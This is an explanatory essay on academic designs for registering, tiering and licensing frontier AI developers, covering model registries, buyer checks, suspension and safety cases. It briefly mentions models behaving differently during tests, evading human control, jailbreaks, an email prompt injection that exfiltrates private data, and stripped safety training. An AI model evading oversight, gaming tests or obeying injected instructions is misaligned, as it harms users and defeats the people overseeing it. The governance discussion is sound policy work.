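# Academic designs for tiered licensing and registration of frontier AI developers

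## What do registration, licensing and tiering mean for frontier AI?

Registration, licensing and tiering are ways for a government to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. Registration requires a developer to tell the government what it is building or offering, while licensing requires it to get permission first. Tiering sorts models or developers into classes and gives the higher classes heavier duties, which can include registration or a licence. Scholars and think tanks began to develop detailed designs for AI in 2023, mostly with the United States in mind, and borrowed from the rules for aircraft, medicines and banks.

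The designs concern a small group of systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

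The definition covers models that *could* have such capabilities, whether or not anyone has found them, because several of the proposed duties apply before anyone can test the model. It excludes narrow systems, even lethal ones. In one experiment, researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such cases, partly because people who build a system to find toxic molecules usually know its purpose. They also conceded that their definition was too loose to put in a statute. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, used a relative definition, covering general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model that rivals have overtaken no longer meets this relative definition, but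 it is as dangerous as before and can still meet the first one.

### The life of a frontier model

A government could first step in when a developer is planning a frontier model, by requiring notice of a large training run or by forbidding it without permission. At this stage the developer decides how large the model will be, what data it will use and how many chips it needs, and commits the money. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) put the figure at over a hundred million and projected that a single model would cost a billion by 2027 if the trend held.

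The next stage is training. To train a language model, a computer repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training then shapes the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A regulator could require tests on the partly trained model. It could also set security standards, because a thief who copies the weights has the model, and that can happen long before release.

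The developer then tests the model, sometimes with outside experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour. A government could prescribe the tests, run some itself or demand to see the results.

A company's staff start using a model before its public release, often during testing. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that this blurs the line between development and deployment. Contract workers also try out unreleased models, and a company might never release a model, instead using it to create intellectual property to sell. A law that applied only after public release would not cover these uses. Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, as one of five major challenges for a licensing scheme.

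Developers usually release a model either by keeping its weights on their own servers and giving customers access through an app or programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

After release, developers and customers retrain the model on specialised data, connect it to search engines and other software, and find better ways of prompting it. Government duties at this stage could include watching for misuse, reporting accidents and repeating the safety tests after important changes.

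### Training compute

Many of the proposed rules depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have decimal places. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days.

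Compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Schuett and colleagues observed that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base pre-training duties on them. But compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a rough proxy for risk. Schuett and colleagues therefore treated a compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act or the 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's 2023 executive order, as a first filter to identify models for closer study.

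### Telling, asking and sorting

A registration rule requires a developer to identify itself and describe its model or training run. The developer can then proceed without passing a test, but it breaks the law if it withholds the information or lies. Anderljung and colleagues counted registration and reporting among the building blocks of any regulatory regime, arguing that regulators who don't know the industry will regulate the wrong things. They also warned that a government file on frontier models would interest spies and criminals, and advised officials to collect only what they clearly need and show it to few people.

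Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until the government permits it, and the government can refuse permission, attach conditions or later withdraw it. An option between registration and licensing is to make safety standards compulsory by law and have a supervisory authority punish developers who break them. The authority might name offenders publicly, fine them or, in egregious cases, bar them from the market. It penalises breaches after they happen, whereas a licensing authority examines the developer's case before permitting the activity.

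Registration can work much like licensing, despite its name, if the regulator can revoke it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can revoke a company's registration, and the company then effectively loses the ability to have its shares publicly traded.

A licence can cover a company (like a banking licence), a single training run, or a finished model (like marketing approval for a drug). This choice determines how often a developer must seek approval, because a company licence can cover many models, while the others require a new decision for each training run or model.

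Licences also differ in when they apply. A deployment licence is permission to release a trained model widely, which Anderljung and colleagues compared to the approval a drug needs before sale. A development licence is permission needed before or during training. They thought it might usefully complement a deployment licence for models capable of large-scale harm, given the risk of theft and how much models are used before release. Its conditions could include adequate security and a risk assessment before each new training run. Salvador calls the most demanding kind of licensing "approval regulation", under which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until experiments on that product have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. Approval regulation requires evidence about the particular model, whereas a company could hold an ordinary licence on the strength of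 its staff and procedures.

Tiering combines these instruments. A tiered law might exempt most models, require registration of larger ones and reserve licensing for the few in the top tier. Even advocates of licensing wanted it confined to the highest-risk activities, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

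### Where the idea came from

The combination was proposed before ChatGPT existed. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the US. Certain complex and dangerous algorithms would need the agency's approval before anyone could sell or distribute them. Tutt, then a lawyer at the Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, gave three reasons for a central expert body: buyers cannot judge opaque products for themselves, courts would be slow to trace a harm back to an algorithm and then to a person, and an algorithm that runs a power grid or assists in surgery can do unusually grave damage.

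Tutt's article already contained a rough tiering scheme. It runs from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, a system that can improve itself recursively. In between are "black box" systems whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. The agency would scrutinise only the most opaque and dangerous types. Its options would range from light measures such as disclosure to approval before sale, which Tutt counted among the most aggressive.

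Tutt's examples, though, were products with a definite job. He suggested that a self-driving car should have to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles. Nobody can write such a standard for a model that drafts contracts, debugs software and answers chemistry questions, because it has no single use to measure. Later authors' main task was to account for models with this range of uses.

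Licensing reached Congress on 19 April 2023. "I think we need a licensing regime," said Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He worried that others would steal American models and use them to develop cyber and biological weapons, and he wanted guarantees of security before companies deployed systems above a certain size and capability. He also made a proposal closer to registration, asking the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it emergency powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models.

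On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to another Senate panel that a new agency license the development of large-scale models, and he also called for independent audits and tests (Quartz, *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*). The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham. The mood had changed by May 2025, when Altman next testified to Congress. He stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, and Fortune (2025) described a largely friendly audience preoccupied with beating China.

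Two papers from July 2023 established the academic basis for the discussion. In one, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large models. The other, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and law, and from companies that its proposed rules would bind, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not every author endorsed every claim, according to a note on its first page.

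### Three reasons for special rules

Governments mostly regulate software where people use it, for example through rules for hospitals or the police. Anderljung and colleagues argue that three problems make existing law inadequate for frontier AI.

They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add compute and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Their examples were modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real, and part of the effect may come from all-or-nothing scoring, which makes steady progress look abrupt. The argument does not depend entirely on jumps, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding abilities that the developer missed. For example, telling a model to reason step by step markedly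 improved its answers. Users also discover failures late. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably keep a released model from causing harm. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in ordinary material, such as a harmless-looking email with text that causes an AI assistant to send out the recipient's private data. Often the harm depends on how people use the output, since the same ability to write copy can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Developers also cannot design safeguards for capabilities they do not know a model has, so this problem compounds the previous one.

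Last comes proliferation. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is cheap, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Models spread when developers publish them, when competitors reproduce them and when someone leaks or steals the weights. The paper's cases vary in force:

| Original model | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta, language) | Users posted the restricted weights online | About a week |
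| ChatGPT (OpenAI, language) | Stanford researchers attempted an imitation, Alpaca, for under $600 | About 3 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, language) | DeepMind developed the stronger Gopher | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, protein structure) | Other researchers published the comparable OpenFold | About 2 years |

LLaMA is the most telling case for a regulator because Meta restricted access to approved researchers and still lost control of the model. Alpaca is weaker evidence than its price suggests, because the paper cites research finding that this kind of imitation falls short of the larger model. The paper does not present the cases as typical, and it treats some of them as benign or beneficial.

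Together, these problems could cause an accident in which a company releases a model without knowing it has a dangerous ability, the safeguards fail to cover that ability, and copies reach criminals or hostile governments outside any regulator's control before anyone notices. Neither rules for hospitals and police forces nor a fine imposed afterwards would prevent this. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation should cover development, release and later modification.

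That is a good argument for acting early, but a less complete one for licensing. A law could require developers to test and secure their models before release, and heavily penalize those that don't, while still letting each company decide whether to release its model. Whether the government should make that decision instead depends on how far it trusts developers to judge their own test results and how well its own officials could judge them.

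## How would a national registry of large models work?

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry as a first step for a government that cannot yet judge frontier models. Officials would learn which models exist and who is building them. At the time, they knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and each company could only guess what its competitors were building. Hadfield and her coauthors thought it undemocratic for a few firms to hold all this knowledge, however careful those firms were. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

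Under their plan, each country would keep a register of generative AI models above a threshold of size and capability. They suggested setting the threshold slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that the duty to register would fall mainly on the next generation. Developers would have to disclose the size of each model, how they trained it, what data they used and what they knew it could do, but they would keep the weights and the data files. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold.

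In the US, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. The authors thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow the registry to start without new legislation. Only the government would see the filings, whereas the draft EU AI Act of the time called for a public database.

Under the proposal, officials would use the filings to enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and to learn about the technology. The registry was also meant to help them decide whom to investigate. Registering would be a small burden for an honest company, so a company that avoided it would attract attention.

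### Where the state's knowledge runs out

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explained the registry plan in terms of legibility, the political scientist James Scott's word for a state's ability to see who and what it governs. Early states imposed surnames and mapped fields so that they could collect taxes, and modern ones register companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices. AI was legible as long as it was built into particular products, such as a bank's credit-scoring software, because officials already knew the bank. General-purpose models are harder to see. A researcher can buy a car and take it apart, but cannot afford to reproduce a frontier model, and its developer keeps its methods secret.

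Hadfield found it striking that the US had no registration rules specifically for AI. New York has since introduced such rules, opening a portal on 10 November 2026 and requiring large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Hadfield also explained that the GPT-4 threshold marked the point beyond which the state does not understand the models, and was never an estimate of when they become dangerous. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a longer design that Hadfield co-wrote, wanted to register every model that might cause significant harm. They noted that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months, so a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A registry of dangerous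 models would therefore have to lower its threshold over time, while a registry of unfamiliar models could raise it as officials came to understand the older ones. A legislature would have to choose between these aims or write two thresholds.

### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to collect only information that served a stated purpose, and mostly information that developers already had. As an example, they proposed that a developer register any model that met at least one of these conditions:

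- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10^12 active parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and some models use only a fraction of them at a time.
- It took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, and either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or has proved able to make dangerous work in such a field easier.

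The figures are meant to exclude every model deployed before 2024. For general-purpose models, the compute condition would usually apply first. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model that only just reached both the data and parameter limits would need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The filing itself is fairly detailed:

| Subject | What the developer files | What it can keep to itself |
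|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, emergency contact | |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and average active parameters | The weights |
| Compute | Operations used in training and later fine-tuning, to within 10% | |
| Hardware | Total capacity of its computing clusters, name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types, such as text, images or genetic data | The data and its sources |
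| Architecture | General type, kinds and number of layers, important innovations | Details that would let a rival copy it |
| Openness | Whether the public can get the weights, data or code | |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any safety tests it ran | |
| Use | Main purposes, other major uses it discovered, how it watches for problems after release | |

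Hadfield's 2026 article would also require developers to disclose their data sources. McKernon and colleagues left this requirement out because companies guard their datasets and fear copyright and privacy lawsuits, and a dispute over it could delay the whole registry.

The developer would register the model before giving the public any access to it. Other industries often register earlier. In the US, drug companies register a new medicine before clinical trials, pesticide makers register before manufacture, and nuclear regulators begin at the design stage. McKernon and colleagues accepted that governments should eventually look at AI models during development too. But they thought early filings would be unreliable for now, because the developer would not yet know the final compute or the test results. They also thought early filing would burden companies that experiment with many models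 they never release.

The proposed registry also needs a rule for what counts as a new model. OpenAI's GPT-3 started as eight models and grew into a group of at least fifty. A developer could therefore register a family of similar models and file in full only when a new version exceeded the family's previous best by a certain margin, such as 20%, in size, compute, data or a measured dangerous capability. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. Any model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family. To discourage companies from putting all their models into one family to save paperwork, the strictest duty that applied to any member would apply to all of them. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

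Only approved officials could read the filings, but anyone could look up whether a developer had registered a model. The Food and Drug Administration similarly publishes drug approvals and basic facts while protecting trade secrets. REACH, the EU's register of chemicals, covers substances made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year and publishes their safety labels but not their full composition. The Federal Select Agent Program, which registers US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, also inspects them and checks the backgrounds of key staff. McKernon and colleagues borrowed many of these regimes' reporting requirements but few of their inspection requirements.

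### The buyer's duty to check

Customers would do most of the enforcement. In the talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield (2023) proposed making it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered model or its services. She compared this with rules requiring banks to check who their customers are and employers to check that new workers have the right to work. The government does not need to send an officer to every bank and workplace, because their own lawyers and compliance staff do the checking to avoid penalties.

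Hadfield's argument was partly economic. Companies spend billions on frontier models because they expect to sell them, so a country that controls access to its market also has some control over the investment. This gives it power over foreign developers, including those its courts can't reach. It would have less power over a hostile government building models for its own use, and Hadfield acknowledged there would be black markets.

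The original proposal applied to individual users as well as companies. By 2026 Hadfield limited the penalties for failing to check to commercial buyers, which is more realistic. McKernon and colleagues still allowed small fines for individuals, but thought prosecuting everyone who used a chatbot would be a poor use of public money. They expected the rule to work mainly between businesses. For example, a phone maker that faced a fine for installing an unregistered model would insist on a contract in which the developer guaranteed that the model was registered.

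The registry would give each model a unique identifier and each developer a digital certificate, so that buyers could easily check that a model was registered. McKernon and colleagues compared the certificate to the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a recognised authority has vouched for a site. They proposed giving buyers 6 to 12 months to learn the rules before the duty to check took effect.

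### From filing to suspension

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. This takes about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model is over the compute limit but under the other two. Before release, the company files its form, which can give any compute figure from 1.35 to 1.65 × 10^26 FLOP. The company reports that it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not test the model's skill at cyberattacks. The registry cannot refuse the filing for this omission, because no test is compulsory. It records the entry and issues an identifier.

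An insurer wants to use the model to process claims. It looks up the identifier, finds a valid registration and signs a contract in which the developer promises to keep the registration valid. Hadfield suggested that a buyer's software might check the registration each time it sent the model a request, though someone would have to build such a system.

Three months later the developer releases an improved version after further training, which brings the total to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 13% more than before, so if little else has changed, the developer only has to report the version's name. It would have to file in full if the new version scored 20% higher on a test of a dangerous capability, but McKernon and colleagues conceded that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

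Then a competitor registers a similar model and discloses that it can break into hospital networks. Officials see from the first developer's filing that the developer never tested for this, and suspend its registration while they investigate. The insurer's next check fails, so the insurer must stop using the model or risk a penalty. Every other commercial customer is in the same position, so the developer loses most of its market at once. Hadfield calls this an off-switch, and in her own example of when to use it, one developer similarly reports a dangerous capability that others have not yet looked for.

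Switching off a model quickly is also a problem, since a hospital or a power company might depend on it. Hadfield would allow suspension when officials detect "significant enough risks", but does not specify how much evidence they would need or whether the developer could respond first. Suspending a company for a false filing is simpler, because officials need only compare the filing with the facts. To suspend a model for being dangerous, they need some idea of how much danger is too much, and the registry was meant to avoid setting such a standard.

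### How cheap and how neutral is it?

The power to suspend brings a registry close to licensing. Hadfield said in her talk that registration would evolve into licensing as the government added required tests or methods. McKernon and colleagues advised against putting standards or licences into the registry and wrote that they did not intend it as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But their list of policies it could support includes licensing, government audits and compulsory off-switches. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which notice of planned training runs could become a duty to submit risk assessments and eventually a requirement to get official approval.

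Registration is therefore neutral only in that it wouldn't commit a government to go further, and the filings might persuade officials that licensing is unnecessary. But a list of models, with their compute and test results, makes it much easier to regulate models, while doing far less to help regulate how employers or hospitals use AI. Opponents of licensing have some reason to be wary of a registry, even if its first version requires very little.

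The work of running a registry is also easy to underestimate. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined registration as one of four popular proposals for regulating AI. Cuéllar, who had helped propose the registry a year earlier, was a co-author. They warned that too broad a rule could overwhelm officials with paperwork, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted over 120,000 models. That is a weak objection to a registry limited to a few frontier developers. But they also warned that officials may need an in-depth audit to check whether a developer's claims are true, and may lack the staff or legal power to conduct it. This problem applies even to a small registry.

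Guha and colleagues' most worrying example is a public database to which sponsors of clinical trials must report their results under federal rules. Fines for late reporting can reach thousands of dollars a day, but one study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% had broken the rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. The buyer's duty to check would help with companies that never register, but an insurer that looks up an identifier learns only that a filing exists, not whether the developer left out an embarrassing test result. But Guha and colleagues also cite research suggesting that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Developers might likewise keep better internal records if they knew they had to file them.

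Filings also go out of date, because changes after release can make a model considerably more capable without triggering a new filing. The 20% rule makes this worse because it mostly measures size, compute and data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is stricter. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must report on a model by the time they put it on the market and within five days of a confirmed update, and must refresh the report at least every six months for their most capable models. McKernon and colleagues considered quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department had proposed in 2024, but judged that they would put constant pressure on companies and reveal little more about safety. A better rule might require a new filing whenever a developer's own tests revealed a new dangerous capability, even if the developer had added little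 compute.

Hackers could also steal the registry's data. McKernon and colleagues note that hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach discovered in 2015. Their design limits the damage from a theft by leaving out weights, datasets and the addresses of data centres. Developers would still submit summaries of successful attempts to get round their safeguards, and a thief could use those summaries to attack models already in public use. Officials could instead collect only the number and type of such attacks and leave the instructions for carrying them out with the company.

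Registering a model does not by itself make it safer. Guha and colleagues argued that the benefits of registration are clearest when the government can use the information to make decisions. Even without standards, the registry could support other rules. If hospitals reported accidents involving AI, for instance, officials would need a reliable list of models to tell whether several reports concerned the same system. They could also warn every registered developer about a flaw that one of them had found. These benefits are modest and depend on staff who understand the filings. McKernon and colleagues wanted the government to run the registry itself, with little outsourcing, so that it would build this expertise. Hadfield has separately proposed that licensed private firms do much of the later regulating.

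### Open weights and internal use

Suspending a model's registration works best when the model stays on its developer's servers. Hadfield's ban on giving away unregistered models would cover open-weight models, so a developer would have to register one before publishing it. Suspension could then stop new commercial contracts and official downloads, but it wouldn't affect copies people already had. McKernon and colleagues noted that users can also remove the safety training cheaply, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2 to create BadLlama. The original developer may not know that a modified copy exists, and the person who made it may never have registered anything.

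Hadfield left open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own work should have to check that the model is registered. She thought this could wait because open models were much smaller than GPT-4 and fell below the frontier. That was already doubtful in 2024, when McKernon and colleagues identified Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B as the model with the largest training dataset they knew of, at about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. Requiring businesses to check the registry regularly would at least reach the larger and more law-abiding users. It would do nothing about criminals, because the only useful check against them comes before a model is published, and a registry without standards does not provide one.

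Registration also should not weigh too heavily on developers of open models. Guha and colleagues pointed out that much public knowledge about large models comes from researchers who study open ones. If registration discouraged open developers, the government could end up knowing less.

Internal use is a larger gap. Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a developer could train its most powerful model and use it for years to write software or design its successors without ever registering it, because the public would have no access to it. They recognised that a model could cause harm before release, but a registry that controls market access has little power over a model its developer doesn't sell.

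One remedy is to require notice before large training runs, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests. Another is to require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In both cases the government would have to detect violations without help from buyers, who cannot check a model they have never heard of.

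## When did its advocates think licensing was justified?

Under a registry, the developer still decides whether to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues considered voluntary certification, legal duties backed by penalties, and licensing as ways to hold that decision to a safety standard. Each option gives the government more power than the one before. They supported licensing only under certain conditions.

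### Three ways to enforce a standard

Under voluntary certification, the government brings developers, researchers and consumer groups together to agree on good practice, and encourages independent bodies to certify the companies that follow it. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was probably too weak even for the leading models of 2023, but they still wanted governments to support it because a later law could use the same tests, auditors and written standards. EU product-safety law has worked in a similar way since the 1980s. The legislation sets a general requirement, such as that a product be "sufficiently robust", and technical standards define what that means.

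The middle option is compulsory standards enforced by a supervisory authority, which would need powers to demand documents, inspect premises and order audits. Companies might also have to report serious accidents. The authority could still act too late, after victims had already lost money. The authors' example of a company that a regulator might exclude from the market was one that had repeatedly released models useful to cybercriminals, ignored explicit instructions to stop and caused billions of dollars of damage.

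Licensing is the top tier because it is meant to prevent damage. A developer would also have to keep meeting the standards to keep its licence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to cover only models that could cause harm too great to remedy adequately afterwards. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that an accident could cost more than the developer could pay. A company that couldn't pay for a disaster also has less reason to fear being sued over it.

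Punishment and prevention overlap in practice, since a regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test before anyone is harmed. Licensing adds the regulator's own assessment of the test results.

### The conditions for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests potential large-scale harm and other regulatory approaches appear inadequate. None of the general-purpose models they knew of seemed dangerous enough, so they thought licensing could be excessive for the AI of the time. The American public may have been more supportive. Their paper cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that found 70% support.

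The paper states the condition about evidence in a weaker and a stronger form. One passage requires evidence of a "potential risk" of large-scale harm, and another requires evidence of a "sufficient chance" of it. A convincing demonstration that a model can break into power stations would establish a potential risk. Establishing a sufficient chance would also require estimating how likely an attack is and deciding how likely it must be to justify licensing. The authors set no figure, and they expected such estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious.

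Advocates also counted only the risk that a model adds. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them is not dangerous in this sense. Better defences also reduce the risk, so the same model could need a licence one year and no longer need one a few years later.

### Why license development too?

Anderljung and colleagues suggested adding a development licence because a deployment licence does not address theft before release or models that a company only uses internally. Besides securing its models and assessing risks before each training run, the holder might have to keep a register of risks and incidents. They also expected that officials who oversaw development would learn about the technology sooner and could update the rules faster.

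Such a licence would also affect a lot of harmless research, including work on making AI safer. The authors warned that burdening safety research would worsen the problem they wanted to solve. They advised governments to take considerable care in deciding whether to regulate development at all, and proposed subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

Internal use has become a more pressing reason for a development licence now that companies use their models to build the next ones. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) is generally cautious about new AI regulation, but found it practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. It also asked who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough for this work. A law that only required the evaluation could let the company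 decide whether the model was safe enough, whereas a development licence would leave that decision to an official.

### What a government needs first

Anderljung and colleagues worried that a government could regulate too early and lock in bad rules. They wanted it to invest in safety standards, tests that show whether a model meets them, and expert staff before it adopted strict enforcement. They also wanted it to base updates to the rules on technical knowledge and to protect companies with fewer resources.

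Standards and tests matter most for licensing, because without them an official has nothing to check an application against. In 2023, experts mostly tested for dangerous capabilities by choosing an undesirable behaviour and improvising ways to provoke it. Some advocates of licensing hoped for tests that would work the same way on every model, depend little on the tester's judgement and strongly indicate whether a model was dangerous.

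Expert staff make regulatory capture less likely, because a regulator is more easily swayed towards the interests of the firms it regulates when its officials depend on those firms to explain the technology. Even a well-staffed regulator can strengthen the largest companies, since they can best afford to comply, and the advocates wanted governments to actively counter this.

The conditions that would make licensing necessary could be met before a government is ready to run it, for example if a dangerous model arrives before the tests and staff are in place. Anderljung and colleagues gave no rule for that situation. They warned against rushing, but also wrote that uncertainty about the best approach should not prevent immediate action.

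### Acting on poor evidence

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, were more willing to act without good tests. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed the national registry. They wrote that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could escape human control, and to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. They argued that governments should now build the capacity to use these powers, which would apply until adequate protections were ready.

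Advocates wanted laws in which strict duties take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators could pass such a law without agreeing on how fast AI will improve, since those who expect slow progress would also expect the strictest duties not to take effect. The trigger would still depend on tests good enough to detect when a model had reached a milestone.

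Bengio and colleagues thought the tests for dangerous abilities were poor. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. An advanced model might also behave differently during a test. They therefore wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by submitting a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Government experts and outside auditors would examine the argument and run their own tests.

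Anderljung and colleagues saw immature tests as a reason not to rush, while Bengio and colleagues saw them as a reason to stop presuming that models are safe. A good reply to Anderljung and colleagues is that companies will keep releasing models based on the same poor tests while the regulator waits for better ones. But dropping the presumption of safety also creates a problem. If no test can rule out a dangerous ability, no developer can fully prove that a model is safe, and a strict regulator would have to refuse every application. Bengio and colleagues proposed large safety margins, which would require a model to stay well below the level considered dangerous, but an official would still have to decide how large the margins should be.

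Schuett and colleagues proposed a way to regulate before detailed standards exist. They distinguished rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Because the risks were poorly understood and many safety practices were new, they recommended starting mostly with principles, for example that developers must reduce risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely watch how companies interpreted these principles, perhaps from permanent desks in the companies' offices. More of the principles would become rules as good practice emerged and officials gained expertise. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report.

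They took no position on whether licensing was the best way to enforce these duties, but their approach would make licensing possible sooner because officials could judge a safety case against a broad principle. The approach depends on their assumption that officials can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can write detailed rules. That assumption is plausible, but officials would still need to understand the subject.

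Schuett and colleagues also assumed that the few frontier developers were rich enough to cope with uncertain rules. That assumption is less convincing for licensing than for fines. A company facing a possible fine can act on its own reading of a vague principle and defend it later, while a company that needs a licence must wait for an official to agree. Vague principles therefore give a licensing official more power to delay a product or favour a competitor. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules towards principles.

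The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a more modest aim for now, saying that the main task of frontier regulation was arguably to help policymakers and the public understand how large the risks were. This aim would suit a government that cannot yet tell whether the conditions for licensing are met.

### Is the danger now great enough?

Much of the debate in 2026 has been about Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in early April. Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that companies could once train, test and then freely deploy their models, but that an ad hoc licensing regime was replacing this freedom.

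Regulators can now identify specific high-risk activities, though the boundaries are hard to draw. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Fable has the same underlying model, plus safeguards that pass risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. Releasing Fable is therefore much less risky than releasing Mythos, but only if the safeguards work. On 12 June the White House restricted foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic temporarily shut them down for everyone. Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards, which apparently prompted the order, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A licensing authority would have to test the safeguards as well as the underlying model.

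Several observers think the evidence of possible large-scale harm is now sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation described Mythos as the first model with genuinely dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mainly supported transparency laws the year before, but wrote in June that "now the risks are clearly here". The same month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Bengio's coauthors, called for licensing and minimum safety standards before companies build or release frontier systems, according to AInauten, an AI news site that summarized his newspaper column.

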